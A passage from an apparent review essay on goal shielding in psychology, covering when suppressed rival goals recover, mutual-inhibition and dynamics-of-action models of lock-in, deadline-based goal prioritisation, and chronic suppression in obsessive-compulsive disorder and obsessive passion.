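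They also raise the possibility that the studies of related words never showed inhibition. If "table" reminds people of the table they have just set, the memory could interrupt them and slow their response. Slow responses would then mean that the finished intention was still active, whereas they are usually taken to mean that it was inhibited. The slow responses to "grape" in Veling and van Knippenberg's experiment were ambiguous in the same way. But if slow responses count as a sign of low activation before people finish and high activation afterwards, response times alone can't test the theory. Errors are easier to interpret, because a person who presses the old key has clearly retrieved the old intention.

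Most of the samples were small, with 9 to 40 people per condition, and the intentions were trivial. Pressing a key has no further purpose, whereas most real actions are steps towards something else. Möschl and colleagues give the example of slicing tomatoes for a salad. Ideas connected with tomatoes might stay active after the slicing and fade only when the salad is ready. The exam is also a step towards a degree, so passing it may release the student only until she thinks of the next one. A goal such as staying healthy has no last step.

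### Making a plan

In *Consider It Done!* (2011), Masicampo and Baumeister tested whether making a plan could stop an unfinished goal from interfering with other tasks. Reminding participants of unfinished goals caused intrusive thoughts while they read something unrelated, made words related to the goals come to mind more easily, and worsened their performance on anagrams. These effects disappeared when participants made specific plans for achieving the goals, even though the goals were still unfinished. The plans worked best for people who later carried them out.

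If this is right, the student could enjoy the party on Saturday, provided she had already decided to work through two past papers at ten on Sunday morning. Her plan would have the opposite effect to an if-then plan to ignore thoughts of the party, because it would make the exam goal less active, so that it no longer suppressed the rival goal.

The improvement on the anagrams suggests that the planned goal was taking up less attention, but it doesn't show that suppressed rivals recovered, because participants had no reason to have been suppressing anagrams. People who kept to the plan also had fewer intrusions, but they may have been calmer about the goal to begin with, which would have made the plan easier to keep. To test whether planning ends the suppression, an experimenter would have to time people's responses to words related to a rival goal before and after they made the plan.

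A plan may also cause mistakes once the goal is complete. In 2013, Bugg, Scullin and McDaniel found that people who had learned their instruction as an if-then plan were more likely to press the key by mistake after the instruction no longer applied. A strong link between a situation and an action can trigger the action even when it is no longer needed. For example, a student who has trained herself to open her notes whenever she sits down at her desk may sleep better before the exam but still reach for her notes the day after.

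### Making enough progress

Suppression could also end when a person is doing well enough on a goal to ease off. The evidence for this concerns what people want to do next. Fishbach and Dhar's students wanted more leisure when they saw an academic success as progress. But they were already thinking about leisure at the time, so their interest could have increased without leisure coming to mind any more easily.

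Success can also strengthen the wish to return to a task. Reeve and colleagues interrupted people who were competing to solve puzzles, and those who had been allowed to win were more likely to resume than those in other groups. Winning may have made the puzzles more enjoyable or given people a reason to continue. So a person who has made progress hasn't necessarily given up the goal, and a student who takes an evening off after a good day's revision may be keener to study the next morning.

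### Giving the goal up

Studies of cancelled intentions give mixed evidence on whether abandoning a goal releases its rivals as finishing it does. In a 1999 study, Marsh, Hicks and Bryan found that words from a script became less accessible when the experimenter cancelled it, as they did when people performed it. But in most of the studies that used cues, people had more trouble with intentions they had never carried out than with ones they had completed. Schaper and Grundgeiger, for example, found more mistaken key presses after a cancelled instruction than after a completed one.

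In *The role of cue salience in prospective memory commission errors*, the experimenter told people to press a key when they saw certain cues, then cancelled the instruction before any cue had appeared. Some people still pressed the key when a cue came up, and more did so when it appeared on a red or blue background. They had never pressed the key in response to a cue before, so habit can't explain the mistake.

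Bugg and Scullin suggest that carrying out an intention leaves a memory of having done it, which acts as a "stop tag" the next time the cue appears. Someone who has only heard that an instruction no longer applies has no such memory. This would explain why people who had responded to four cues made fewer mistakes later than people who had responded to none, even though one might expect practice to strengthen the response. On this view, a student who sits the exam has a clearer signal to stop than one who hears that the lecturer has cancelled it.

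Neither student has given up, though. A participant loses nothing when an experimenter cancels an instruction, but a person who abandons a goal may still want it. Kappes and Oettingen (2014) describe mental contrasting, in which a person imagines achieving a wish, such as finishing a presentation over the weekend, and then thinks about what stands in the way, such as a party on Saturday night. People with high expectations of success then pursue the goal more tenaciously, and people with low expectations become more likely to let it go. From this we can predict who is likely to disengage, but not how soon their other goals come back to mind.

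### When the opposite goal gains

Laran, Janiszewski and Cunha (2008) argue in *Context-Dependent Effects of Goal Primes* that when people release a goal, they can become more inclined to act against it than if nothing had activated it. They had 830 business students unscramble sentences that suggested having fun, impressing others or neither, and then choose a restaurant for a dinner with friends or family. Half of the 16 restaurants were casual and fun, and half were upscale.

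The students' choices tended to match the goal the sentences had suggested when the dinner was that evening, and to go against it when the dinner was a month away. Laran and colleagues had expected this reversal because students rarely book a restaurant so far ahead. In their theory, people pursue an activated goal in familiar situations and release it in unfamiliar ones, where experience has not taught them how to pursue it.

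People often choose differently for the future, so distance in time alone might have produced the reversal, without any release. To test this, Laran and colleagues ran another experiment in which choosing for the future was common and choosing for the present was unusual. The pattern reversed, which supports their explanation. They also found that in unusual situations, ideas that conflicted with the activated goal were more accessible than ideas that agreed with it.

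This last result comes closest of those here to measuring a rival after release, but it compares one set of ideas with another. The conflicting ideas could have risen above their usual level, or the ideas that agreed with the goal could have dropped. These are the last two rows in the table of outcomes after the exam, and only the last row is a rebound in the rival itself. Students' choices of restaurant can't show which happened, because they also depend only on which goal is stronger.

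Laran and colleagues also cite everyday examples. Dieters who break their diet eat more that day than they usually do, and people who firmly resolve to have no more than three drinks but exceed that limit drink more than people who only meant to try to stick to it. The release of suppressed goals could explain both, but so could a belief that the day is already ruined. People who make firm resolutions about drinking may also be the ones who find it hardest to stop.

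All of this assumes that words can activate a goal strongly enough for people to satisfy or release it. The largest test of that assumption was a replication of an experiment by Albarracín and colleagues (2008), and its results were discouraging. The original experiment used words to give 98 people a general goal of being active or inactive, or no goal. Some then had a chance to satisfy the goal before a task that measured how much thinking they did. People with an unsatisfied action goal did more thinking than people with no goal, and people with an unsatisfied inaction goal did less. Satisfying the goal weakened its influence, as expected if satisfaction releases a goal.

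Sonnleitner and Voracek did not find this pattern when they repeated the experiment with 105 people in Germany. *Many Labs 5* then repeated it with 1,690 people at seven American colleges and universities, using both the original word task and scrambled sentences like those in the restaurant study. The results largely matched the German ones. With either method, the effects accounted for at most half a per cent of the variation, and the choice of method made no detectable difference.

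The failure removes one of the few experiments that directly compared satisfied and unsatisfied goals, and it gives reason to doubt the restaurant results until someone repeats those too. It doesn't show that satisfied goals stay active, because the words may never have given people a goal to satisfy. Studies in which people know what their goal is, such as Marsh's scripts, avoid this problem.

### Following one rival from start to finish

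None of these experiments measured the same rival goal before, during and after the pursuit of a focal goal, so we can't say how quickly rivals recover by any of the four routes. The closest estimate comes from task switching, where the inhibition of a task that people have just left seems to fade within seconds. A goal that someone has put off for weeks may take much longer to recover.

An experiment could fill the gap by having students name a goal they care about and a rival to it, then giving them an hour's work on the focal goal. The experimenters would time how quickly students recognised words related to each goal, as well as ordinary words, before the work began, halfway through, and at several points afterwards. Some students would finish the work, some would stop early with a plan to complete it, some would be told they had done enough, and some would choose to give up. If shielding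 inhibits the rival, students should recognise its words more slowly halfway through than at the start, and the later timings would show how long the slowing lasted. The students who gave up would be hard to compare with the others, because they were probably less committed to the goal from the start and may have had less suppression to recover from.

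## When competing goals take turns and when one locks in

After the exam, the student's goal of seeing friends might recover at once, recover late or stay suppressed. A single mechanism can produce all three outcomes, and a simple mathematical model shows which conditions lead to each. The model also precisely defines lock-in, a state in which the focal goal stays in control even though a rival now has the stronger claim.

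### Two goals that inhibit each other

Marius Usher and James McClelland introduced the model in *The time course of perceptual choice* (2001) to explain quick decisions about what people see. In a common test of such decisions, an animal watches a cloud of dots, some of which drift the same way, and moves its eyes to show which way that is. The model has one unit for each possible answer. A unit gains activation from evidence for its answer, loses some through decay, and loses more because the other unit inhibits it. Bogacz, Usher and colleagues (2012), in *Extending a biologically inspired model of choice*, review the equations. With goals in place of answers, they become:

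Change in exam goal = exam input − k × exam goal − b × party goal

Change in party goal = party input − k × party goal − b × exam goal

A goal's input is whatever supports it at the moment, such as its value to the student and any reminders of it. The decay rate k is how fast a goal fades without input, and b is how strongly each goal inhibits the other. Neither goal can fall below zero. This example leaves out the original model's random noise, and the numbers that follow are illustrative, not fitted to data.

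Let k be 1, the exam's input 1.0 and the party's input 0.8. If the student had no exam, the party goal would settle at its resting level of 0.8, where decay cancels its input. If the goals competed without inhibition (b = 0), the exam goal would settle at 1.0 and the party goal would stay at 0.8.

With b at 0.5, the exam goal settles at 0.8 and the party goal at 0.4. At these levels, the party goal gains 0.8 from its input and loses 0.4 to decay and 0.4 to inhibition. With b at 0.9, the exam goal settles at 1.0 and the party goal falls to zero, because inhibition of 0.9 exceeds its input of 0.8.

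Now suppose the lecturer announces that the exam counts for only part of the mark, which lowers its input to 0.6, and later cancels it, which lowers its input to 0.1. The table shows where the two goals settle after each change.

| Inhibition (b) | Exam input 1.0 | Exam input falls to 0.6 | Exam input falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Exam 0.8, party 0.4 | Exam 0.27, party 0.67 | Exam 0, party 0.8 |
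| 0.9 | Exam 1.0, party 0 | Exam 0, party 0.8 | Exam 0, party 0.8 |
| 1.5 | Exam 1.0, party 0 | Exam 0.6, party 0 | Exam 0, party 0.8 |

In the first two rows, the goal with more input is always the more active one. In the last row, the exam goal stays more active at 0.6 although the party has an input of 0.8. An exam goal at 0.6 still takes away 0.9 from the party goal, which can't rise above zero until the exam's input falls below 0.8 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.53. Between 0.8 and 0.53, the student keeps revising even though the party has more input, and she never stops if the exam's input never falls below 0.53 and the party's stays the same.

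Lock-in can also favour the party. If the student is already at the party when b is 1.5, the exam goal can regain control only when its input rises above 1.5 × 0.8, or 1.2. An exam input of 1.0 would have kept her studying if she were already at her desk, but it is too weak to make her leave the party.

### Why the balance with decay matters

To see where the change comes from, take the gap between the two goals. While both are above zero, subtracting one equation from the other gives:

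Change in gap = difference in inputs + (b − k) × gap

When inhibition is weaker than decay, the last term shrinks the gap, so an early lead fades and the current inputs determine which goal is stronger. If inhibition exceeds decay, the term widens the gap and a lead reinforces itself. With b at 1.5 and the original inputs, the party goal needs a head start of only 0.4 to overcome the exam goal's stronger input. Messages from several friends before the student opens her notes might provide that head start.

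Lock-in therefore depends on whether b is larger than k, and we can't infer that from how deeply the rival goal is suppressed. While the exam's input is 1.0, the party goal is at zero whether b is 0.9 or 1.5. Someone who timed the student's response to "party" while she was revising would get the same result in both cases, so the experiments on shielding can't show whether people are prone to lock-in. To find out, an experimenter has to weaken the focal goal and see what happens.

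Stronger inhibition would also delay the start of recovery. When the exam's input drops suddenly from 1.0 to 0.1, the exam goal takes a little while to fade. The party goal starts to recover after 0.13 time units if b is 0.9, but after 0.73 if b is 1.5, where one unit is the time in which a goal without input loses about 63 per cent of its activation. If a unit lasted an hour, recovery would start after about 8 minutes in the first case and 44 minutes in the second.

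Usher and McClelland tested the balance between inhibition and decay by varying when the evidence for each of two answers arrived. Early evidence should matter most if inhibition is stronger, because an early lead grows, while late evidence should matter most if decay is stronger, because the effect of earlier evidence fades. Bogacz and colleagues report that people differed significantly. Some gave more weight to early evidence, some to late evidence, and some weighed both equally, which makes decisions most accurate.

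So people can fall on either side of the line, at least in brief decisions about what they see. This doesn't show that the same person falls on the same side when choosing between goals that last for weeks. The units in the original model also stop competing once one reaches a threshold and the person responds, whereas goals keep competing after the student has sat down to work.

The rule that activation can't fall below zero also matters. Without it, setting b to 0.9 would push the party goal down to −0.53. Inhibition from a negative goal counts as support, so the exam goal would rise to 1.47, and suppressing the party goal would make the student revise harder. Bogacz and colleagues simulated a choice among ten directions of movement and found that adding this floor cut decision time by about 25 per cent at the same error rate. The floor helps because options with little support stop affecting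 the others. This could be useful to someone with 15 goals, most of which have nothing to do with what she is doing.

### Needs that grow while they wait

In the example so far, the inputs change only when something happens to the student. Many goals also change because of what she does. She gets hungrier the longer she works, and less hungry as she eats. In 1970, John Atkinson and David Birch made this the centre of a theory they called the dynamics of action, which Revelle (2008), in *Cues, Tendencies and Actions*, restates and revises. Each activity has a tendency, a wish to do it that persists until the person satisfies it. Circumstances strengthen the tendency by an amount F in each period, and doing the activity weakens it in proportion to its current strength:

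Change in tendency while doing something else = F

Change in tendency while doing the activity = F − c × tendency

The number c is the activity's consummatory value, or how quickly doing it satisfies the wish. In Revelle's example, eating peanuts has a smaller c than eating chocolate cake. The person always does whichever activity has the strongest tendency at the time.

Suppose F is 1 per hour for revising and 0.5 per hour for seeing friends, and c is 0.2 for both. While the student revises, her tendency to revise levels off at 1 ÷ 0.2, which is 5. Her tendency to see friends grows by 0.5 an hour without limit, so if it starts at zero, it catches up after ten hours and she goes out. A smaller F for seeing friends would only delay the switch. The theory therefore rules out permanent lock-in as long as something keeps stimulating the rival tendency and the current activity keeps satisfying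 its own.

Atkinson and Birch do include a kind of inhibition, a tendency not to do something, which they call negaction. But it comes from unpleasant aspects of the activity itself, such as the chance of failing, and not from the person's other goals. Negaction levels off while the wish to act keeps growing, so fear of failure makes a student start work later but doesn't stop her for good.

Always doing whatever has the strongest tendency creates a problem that Revelle calls chatter. As soon as the student arrives at the party, her wish to see friends starts to fall by 0.5 an hour and her wish to revise starts to rise by 1 an hour. Revising immediately becomes the stronger tendency again, so under this rule she would turn round at the door, and again when she reached her desk. Atkinson and Birch avoided this by adding delays. A new activity has a little time before its tendency starts to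 fall, just as the first mouthful of pizza doesn't reduce the need for pizza.

Revelle's solution is to give actions their own momentum and let them inhibit one another, while the tendencies behind them rise and fall separately. He simulated three incompatible actions, each of which inhibited the others with a weight of 1.0 and itself with a weight of 0.06 or less. An imbalance that large would produce lock-in under the two-goal model, but here the actions took turns because each one used up the tendency behind it while the other tendencies grew.

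The same thing would happen in the two-goal model if revising lowered the exam goal's input. With b at 1.5 and each hour of work lowering that input by 0.1, it would fall from 1.0 to below 0.53 in just under five hours, and the party goal would recover. The party goal could also recover if its input rose above 1.5 while the student neglected it, because an exam goal at 1.0 couldn't suppress an input that large. Strong inhibition thus leads to lasting lock-in only when pursuing the focal goal doesn't satisfy it and neglecting the rival doesn't make it more pressing. Eating fails the first condition because it satisfies hunger, but trying to become rich or thin might meet it if each success only raises the target.

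Revelle's simulation also suggests that how long people persist is a poor guide to how much they want something. One action had half the cue strength of another (2 versus 4) but lasted longer once started, because it satisfied its tendency only a quarter as fast as the other did.

Revelle offers the revised model mainly as a demonstration. He used it to simulate conversation, with each speaker inhibiting the others. In a 1974 study by Antill, extraverts did relatively more of the talking as groups grew larger, and introverts did less. Revelle notes that changing only the group size in the model doesn't reproduce this.

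### Distance, deadlines and the chance of success

People at work often switch between goals in a more calculated way, because one project has fallen behind or its deadline is close. Vancouver, Weinhardt and Schmidt modelled such decisions in *A Formal, Computational Theory of Multiple-Goal Pursuit* (2010) to explain an experiment by Schmidt and DeShon. Participants in the experiment made class schedules for students at two imaginary colleges, one student at a time, while new students kept joining the queues. They mostly worked on the college with the longer queue, but shifted to the one with the shorter queue as the deadline approached.

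In the model, a goal's priority is its valence multiplied by its expectancy. Valence is the immediate value of working on the goal, and it grows with the distance still to go. Expectancy is how likely the person thinks she is to succeed. Early on, valence matters most, so people work on whichever goal is further behind. As they make progress on it, the other goal becomes more pressing, so the goals take turns. Near the end, expectancy matters most, and people concentrate on the goal they can still reach.

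All the goals in that research shared one deadline. The model also implied that a closer deadline would make people less likely to work on a goal, since they would have less chance of reaching it. Ballard, Vancouver and Neal, in *On the pursuit of multiple goals with different deadlines*, thought this was wrong when goals have different deadlines, and compared several revisions of the model. In the most successful one, valence depends on time pressure instead of distance, and people discount goals whose deadlines are far away:

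Time pressure = time required ÷ time available

Expectancy = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−γ × (time available − time required)))

Priority = time pressure × expectancy ÷ (1 + Γ × time available)

Here γ measures how sensitive a person is to having time to spare, and Γ measures how strongly she discounts the future. When the time available equals the time required, expectancy is one half.

Suppose the student needs eight hours of revision and has ten hours left before the exam. She also needs eight hours for an essay due after 40 hours of working time. If γ is 1 and Γ is 0.1, the exam's priority is 0.35 and the essay's is 0.04, so she revises. If she then wastes six hours, she has four hours left for eight hours of revision. Time pressure has increased, but her expectancy has dropped from 0.88 to 0.02, so the exam's priority falls to 0.03. The essay's priority has risen only to 0.05, but it is now the higher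 of the two, so she switches to the essay and may never return to revising. Someone watching her could easily mistake this for suppression of the exam goal, although no inhibition was involved.

Ballard and colleagues tested the revisions in four experiments with a computer farming game. Students looked after two crops and chose which one to water each week, trying to get both to 180 centimetres by the end of their growing seasons. In the first experiment, a watered crop grew by 6 centimetres on average and an unwatered one stayed about the same. One crop always started at 90 centimetres with 30 weeks to grow, while the experimenters varied the other's starting height and gave it between 10 and 50 weeks. When a crop's season ended, a new crop took its place, so students couldn't expect to water only the remaining crop once the shorter season was over.

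The 48 students in this experiment generally favoured a crop more when its deadline was shorter. The exception was a crop that started 150 centimetres below its target. It would have needed about 25 weeks of watering, so a 10-week deadline made it hopeless, and students seem to have given up on it.

A shorter deadline also increases time pressure, so in the second experiment Ballard and colleagues kept time pressure constant by making the crop grow faster when it had less time or further to go. The 36 students still favoured short deadlines. The equation fitted to 35,682 choices implies that a typical student chose the crop about 60 per cent of the time when it had 10 weeks left and 41 per cent when it had 50. This is good evidence that people discount distant deadlines as well as responding to time pressure.

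In the third experiment, when the deadline was short, students favoured a crop most if the time pressure was moderate, and less if the crop needed hardly any attention or was almost impossible to save. Across all four experiments, the version of the model with both time pressure and discounting best accounted for the choices of 123 of the 178 participants. The original model was best for only 15.

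These experiments show that people can alternate sensibly between goals without needing a process that suppresses the one they have put aside, but they don't rule out such a process. Both crops were on the screen throughout, so students never had to bring the neglected one to mind, and switching took a single key press. Deciding between the crops was also their only task. Alister, Ballard and Herbert note in *Pursuing Multiple Goals under Time Pressure* that it is unclear whether people weigh their goals this carefully when they have little time to deliberate. A student absorbed in her notes may not be considering the essay at all.

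### Choosing a goal and being engaged in it

In the models of Vancouver and Ballard, a person values goals in the same way before and after she starts on one. O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014), in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, propose that the brain values goals differently in these two phases. While choosing a goal, people weigh costs and benefits carefully and may find it hard to commit. Once they are pursuing one, they judge what is worth doing mainly by whether it advances that goal. Each step forward releases dopamine, which reinforces the actions that led to the progress. The theory gives a central role to the lower and inner parts of the prefrontal cortex, which represent emotionally important outcomes.

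O'Reilly and colleagues use solitaire as an example. Few people would decide after careful thought to spend three hours sorting cards on a screen, but many do once they have started, because the game keeps showing them small signs of progress. The researchers see a benefit in staying with a goal once it is chosen, since a person who reconsidered her choice every minute would never give it a fair trial. The brain still keeps a more balanced record of what the activity was worth, but that record affects behaviour only when the person next chooses a goal. This could explain why someone who worked on a paper with little sense of effort puts off starting the next one.

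People can disengage from a goal before they reach it. When progress stalls for long enough, they reconsider, but O'Reilly and colleagues think they change their plans much more readily than their goals. A student who is getting nowhere with her notes would try past papers before she gave up on the exam. People who see steady signs of progress towards a worthless goal don't have stalled progress to prompt them to reconsider.

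This theory can also produce lock-in without inhibition. Suppose that being engaged in a goal adds 0.4 to its value (an invented number) and that goals don't inhibit each other. The student chooses the exam, worth 1.0, over the party, worth 0.8. The exam is now worth 1.4 to her, so she will keep preferring it as long as its own value stays above 0.4. The party goal stays at its resting level throughout. The example shows that a person who persists with a weaker goal hasn't necessarily suppressed the stronger one.

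The evidence for the two modes is still thin. O'Reilly and colleagues start from everyday observations, such as children's absorption in Lego and adults' reluctance to walk out of bad films, and build a computer model to show that the proposed brain mechanism could work. But people may also finish a bad film because they have paid for the ticket or don't want to disturb the rest of the row.

Muraven (2017), in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, draws on research on people to suggest another safeguard against lock-in. People switch goals when they reach one, meet an obstacle or notice a cue for something more important, but they may also switch because suppressing the other goals becomes tiring. He argues that suppression in an artificial system should likewise weaken the longer it lasts, even when the current goal is going well. This is a design proposal, and he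 gives no measurements of suppressed goals.

In the two-goal model, such fatigue would lower b over time. If the exam's input has fallen to 0.6 and b starts at 1.5, the party goal begins to recover when b drops below 1.33, which ends the lock-in. But if the exam's input is still 1.0, a lower b only lets the student think about the party again. The exam stays in control because, once b is below k, the goal with more input is always the more active one. For fatigue to make her switch to the party in this case, it would also have to reduce the exam's input.

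### Telling the models apart

All these models can explain why someone stays with a goal for a while and then leaves it, so observing when people switch is a weak test of which model is right. Their predictions differ more about what happens to the rival goal while the person pursues the focal one, and about what happens when the focal goal's value slowly falls and then rises again.

| Model | Rival during pursuit of the focal goal | Where people switch as the focal goal's value falls and rises |
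|---|---|---|
| Two goals, inhibition weaker than decay | Below its resting level | At the same value both ways |
| Two goals, inhibition stronger than decay | Below its resting level | At a lower value on the way down than on the way up |
| Atkinson and Birch | Grows stronger the longer it waits | Depends on how long each goal has waited |
| Ballard and colleagues | Changes only with its own progress and deadline | At the same value both ways, if progress and time left are equal |
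| O'Reilly and colleagues | Need not change | At a lower value on the way down than on the way up |

Atkinson and Birch's prediction is about how much a person wants to do something, so response times can test it only if people think more readily of things they want more. If they do, students should recognise "party" faster after three hours of revision than after one. If revision inhibits the competing goal, they should still be slower after three hours than before they began.

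To test for lock-in, an experimenter could pay people for each item they complete on either of two tasks and let them switch whenever they like. The pay for one task would fall in small steps and then rise again, while the pay for the other stayed constant. People who left the first task only when it paid much less than the second, and came back only when it paid much more, would show the pattern in the last row of the table of inputs. They might also behave this way just because they find switching a nuisance, so the experimenter could charge a known fee for each switch in some sessions to see how much reluctance an ordinary cost produces.

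That would still leave two explanations for any lock-in: inhibition of the rival and the extra value of being engaged. Asking people every few minutes to choose again might help separate them, because it should return people to the careful weighing of goal selection, but the question would also remind them of the other task. In the two-goal model, with b at 1.5 and the focal goal's input at 0.6, a reminder that raised the rival's input from 0.8 to just over 0.9 would end the suppression. The experimenter would therefore have to time people's responses to words for the other task just before each question. If those words were as accessible as at the start, inhibition could not be what kept people at the worse-paid task.

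## When suppression becomes chronic

The student can see her friends again once the exam ends. But some people neglect their friends, health and family for years for the sake of a job, a sport or a political cause, which can look like shielding that never stops. Psychologists have suggested that this might happen when a person repeatedly turns down the same rival goal, pursues a goal that has no clear end, ties her self-worth to a goal, or lives surrounded by reminders of it. These explanations are hard to compare until we decide what "chronic" means, because the word can describe at least three conditions.

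### Three students who are slow to think of parties

Suppose that for months three students have been slow to recognise the word "party". One of them, Anna, strongly shields whatever goal she is pursuing. She suppresses thoughts of parties when she revises and thoughts of revision when she plans a party. Her suppression is chronic in the sense that it reflects a stable trait.

Beth shields her goals no more than most people do, but her father rings every day to ask about her marks, and her notes cover the kitchen table. These reminders always reactivate her exam goal before her party goal has recovered from being suppressed.

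Clara's exams ended in June. It is now August and nothing reminds her of them, but "party" still comes to mind slowly. Only her suppression is chronic in the strict sense, because it has outlasted its trigger.

| Student | Why she is slow | After a month without reminders of exams | When she takes up a new goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | She shields every goal strongly | Thinks of parties normally | Suppresses the new goal's rivals strongly |
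| Beth | Something keeps reactivating the exam goal | Thinks of parties normally | Shields the new goal about as much as other people do |
| Clara | The suppression has outlasted the exams | Is still slow to think of parties | Shields the new goal about as much as other people do |

Testing the students every week in term time would not tell them apart. Beth's surroundings don't change during term, so her score would be as steady as one caused by a trait.

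### Turning down the same rival

If turning down a rival goal strengthens an inhibitory link to it, as Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski proposed, a student who has turned down dozens of parties should suppress the next one more quickly or more strongly. But the link suppresses the rival only while the focal goal is active. Once she has graduated and no longer thinks about exams, she should have no trouble thinking about parties, however many she missed. Repetition alone would make suppression return more reliably, but it wouldn't make it last beyond the exams.

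Practice could also gradually produce lock-in. In the model of two goals that inhibit each other, suppose that inhibition starts at 0.5, half the rate of decay, and rises by 0.05 (an invented figure) each time the student turns down a party. If the exam's input is 1.0 and the party's is 0.8, then after she has turned down six parties, the party goal drops to zero while she revises. After eleven, inhibition exceeds decay, and she would carry on revising even if the exam became slightly less valuable to her than the party. Her response times would show no visible change between the sixth party and the eleventh.

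The evidence for a learned link is mostly indirect. Fishbach and her colleagues compared people with different records of resisting temptation, and Veling and van Knippenberg studied intentions formed only minutes earlier, so neither study shows how suppression changes as a person keeps rejecting the same rival goal.

A study that followed people over time would also have to rule out disuse. Someone who never goes to parties thinks about them less, and "party" may come to mind slowly for that reason alone. If an inhibitory link is the cause, she should be slow after seeing "exam" but not after seeing "table", whereas disuse should make her slow after either word. The difference also matters outside the laboratory, because taking away the exam would free a goal that the exam was suppressing, but a goal that had faded from disuse might need reviving.

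### Goals without a stopping signal

Liberman and Dar (2009), in *Normal and Pathological Consequences of Encountering Difficulties in Monitoring Progress toward Goals*, ask how people know when to stop. They start from a model in which a person compares her situation with the one she wants, acts if there is a gap, and repeats this until she finds none. This works well for picking up a cup, but many goals don't allow such a clear comparison.

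Liberman and Dar describe three difficulties. The goal may be vague, as when someone wants to be considerate. Progress may be hard to see, as in an interview where the candidate can't tell what the panel thinks of her. Or a person may see progress without knowing whether her own efforts caused it. Prevention goals are especially awkward. A health official who wants to prevent an epidemic can't treat a day without one as completion, because an epidemic could start the next day.

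People can respond by monitoring their progress more loosely or more closely. Liberman and Dar compare two tourists walking to the Eiffel Tower. One keeps consulting her map, so she concentrates on getting there and may miss other attractions, while the other has no map and is freer to look around. They expect closer monitoring to make the goal more accessible during pursuit and less accessible afterwards, with a sharper drop, though they say research on this is lacking. The expected drop also rests on the picture experiments by Förster, Liberman and Higgins, which still need independent replication. If both predictions are right, a person who monitors a goal closely would focus on it intensely and then let go of it completely when it ends, but she would not get that release from a goal that has no end.

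Liberman and Dar apply this to obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people have distressing, repetitive thoughts and feel driven to repeat certain acts. People with the disorder have many goals that are about preventing harm, such as not running anyone over, and others that have no obvious finishing point, such as getting their hands completely free of germs, since nobody can see whether any germs remain. They also find it hard to relax their monitoring, because the stakes seem enormous to them and they tend to have a strong need for control and closure.

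They may therefore replace the goal with something easier to check. One of Dar's patients, a schoolboy, began to doubt that he understood his lessons, and the more he examined his understanding, the less sure he felt. He made a rule that he had to know the material by heart. He could at least test whether he had memorised a page, though he could memorise it without understanding it.

Two lines of research support the idea that a missing signal prolongs an activity. In a 2005 study by Woody and colleagues, healthy volunteers washed their hands more intensively after a hypnotic suggestion blocked the satisfaction that washing usually brings. Joel and her colleagues found that rats pressed a lever excessively when the experimenters weakened the feedback from pressing it. Because the experimenters changed the signal themselves, these studies are better evidence than a survey of patients would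 be. Liberman and Dar also mention a woman who worried constantly that some disaster would befall her parents. When her mother developed cancer, the woman's anxiety fell at once and she looked after her mother effectively. Liberman and Dar think people with such worries may cope better after a disaster because they can finally see whether their efforts help, although a single case can't show that this was the reason.

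None of this research measured rival goals. Washing for longer doesn't show that other goals have become harder to bring to mind, and obsessions may even be a failure of shielding. A patient who can't follow a conversation because she keeps wondering whether she locked the door is failing to shield the conversation. She also seems more like Beth than Clara, because each check reminds her of the danger. These reminders come from her own monitoring, so she can't escape them by going on holiday.

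### Goals that have failed

A person who fails at a goal gets no signal of success either, and she may have no second chance. *Predicting subsequent task performance from goal motivation and goal failure* (Healy, Ntoumanis and colleagues, 2015) describes earlier experiments in which people with an unfulfilled goal did worse on tests of reasoning and impulse control. The effect was largest in people who generally see their goals through, and it disappeared once participants had completed the goal. But participants may have thought they could still succeed later, so Healy and colleagues wanted to know what happens when the opportunity has gone.

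In one experiment, 136 athletes watched a video of an actor who was pursuing a goal either because it was important and enjoyable or to avoid feeling guilty. They then tried to cover a set distance in eight minutes on an exercise bike. False feedback made it appear that some had beaten the target by about 10 per cent and that others had missed it by about the same amount. Afterwards, the athletes joined up numbers and letters in order, identified letters that appeared on the opposite side of the screen from a distracting flash, and moved a wand along a bent wire without touching it.

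Athletes who thought they had failed did no worse on any of these tasks than those who thought they had succeeded, and the videos made no difference. The study had enough people to detect a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed a small one. An eight-minute cycling target set by someone else is also easy to forget. Missing it is very different from missing the Olympics after ten years of training, so the result doesn't show that people get over failures they care about.

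People's reasons for pursuing a goal may affect how easily they let go of it. Healy and colleagues cite research in which athletes who had freely chosen their goal found it harder to stop thinking about it once it became unattainable. They also found it easier to take up another goal that served the same purpose, as long as they realised early enough that the first was hopeless. So a goal can stay on a person's mind without keeping her from pursuing an alternative.

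### When self-worth depends on the goal

The best-developed research on lasting neglect of other goals concerns passion. In *Les Passions de l'Âme*, Vallerand, Blanchard and colleagues define a passion as a strong inclination towards an activity that a person likes, finds important and spends time on. They distinguish two types by how the activity becomes part of the person's identity. Someone with a harmonious passion has freely accepted the activity as important, and it fits in with the rest of her life. Someone with an obsessive passion feels pressure to do the activity, either because her self-esteem or acceptance by others depends on it or because she can't control the excitement it gives her. She therefore persists even when it damages her relationships or work.

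In their first study, published in 2003, they asked 539 college students about an activity dear to them. The students named more than 150 activities, most often dance, hockey and skiing, and had been doing them for nearly six years on average. They rated statements about each type of passion on a scale from 1 to 7. In the version for guitarists, one statement about obsessive passion is that playing is so exciting that they sometimes lose control over it.

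This scale creates a problem for research on shielding. Its statements about obsessive passion were written to cover conflict with the rest of a person's life, and those about harmonious passion to cover the absence of conflict. People who score high on obsession have already said, in effect, that their other goals suffer, so if they also report neglecting those goals, the finding is partly true by definition. Measuring accessibility would be more informative, because nobody can infer from the questionnaire how quickly a person recognises a word.

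*When Passion Makes the Heart Grow Colder* (Bélanger, Lafrenière and colleagues, 2013) directly linked passion to the suppression of alternative goals. Kruglanski, who had helped introduce goal shielding, was a co-author. *Ideological Passion and Radical Activism* (Bélanger, Adam-Troian and colleagues, 2021) later summarized that work, reporting that people with an obsessive passion automatically suppress competing goals and that both types of passion are associated with equally strong commitment.

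If that is right, it complicates the original theory, in which stronger commitment leads to stronger shielding. Two guitarists could be equally devoted to music, yet only the one whose self-worth depended on it would find it hard to think of her family while practising. Studies that measured commitment without asking why people were committed may have grouped both kinds of commitment together.

In *How passionate individuals regulate their activity with other life domains*, Bélanger, Schumpe and Nisa (2019) found across four studies that harmonious passion was associated with a preference for means that serve several goals at once, and obsessive passion with a preference for means that serve the passion at the expense of other goals. For example, a harmoniously passionate runner might train with her friends, while an obsessive one might prefer a programme that leaves her no time to see them.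 The tendency to suppress conflicting goals statistically accounted for the link between obsessive passion and means that harm other goals.

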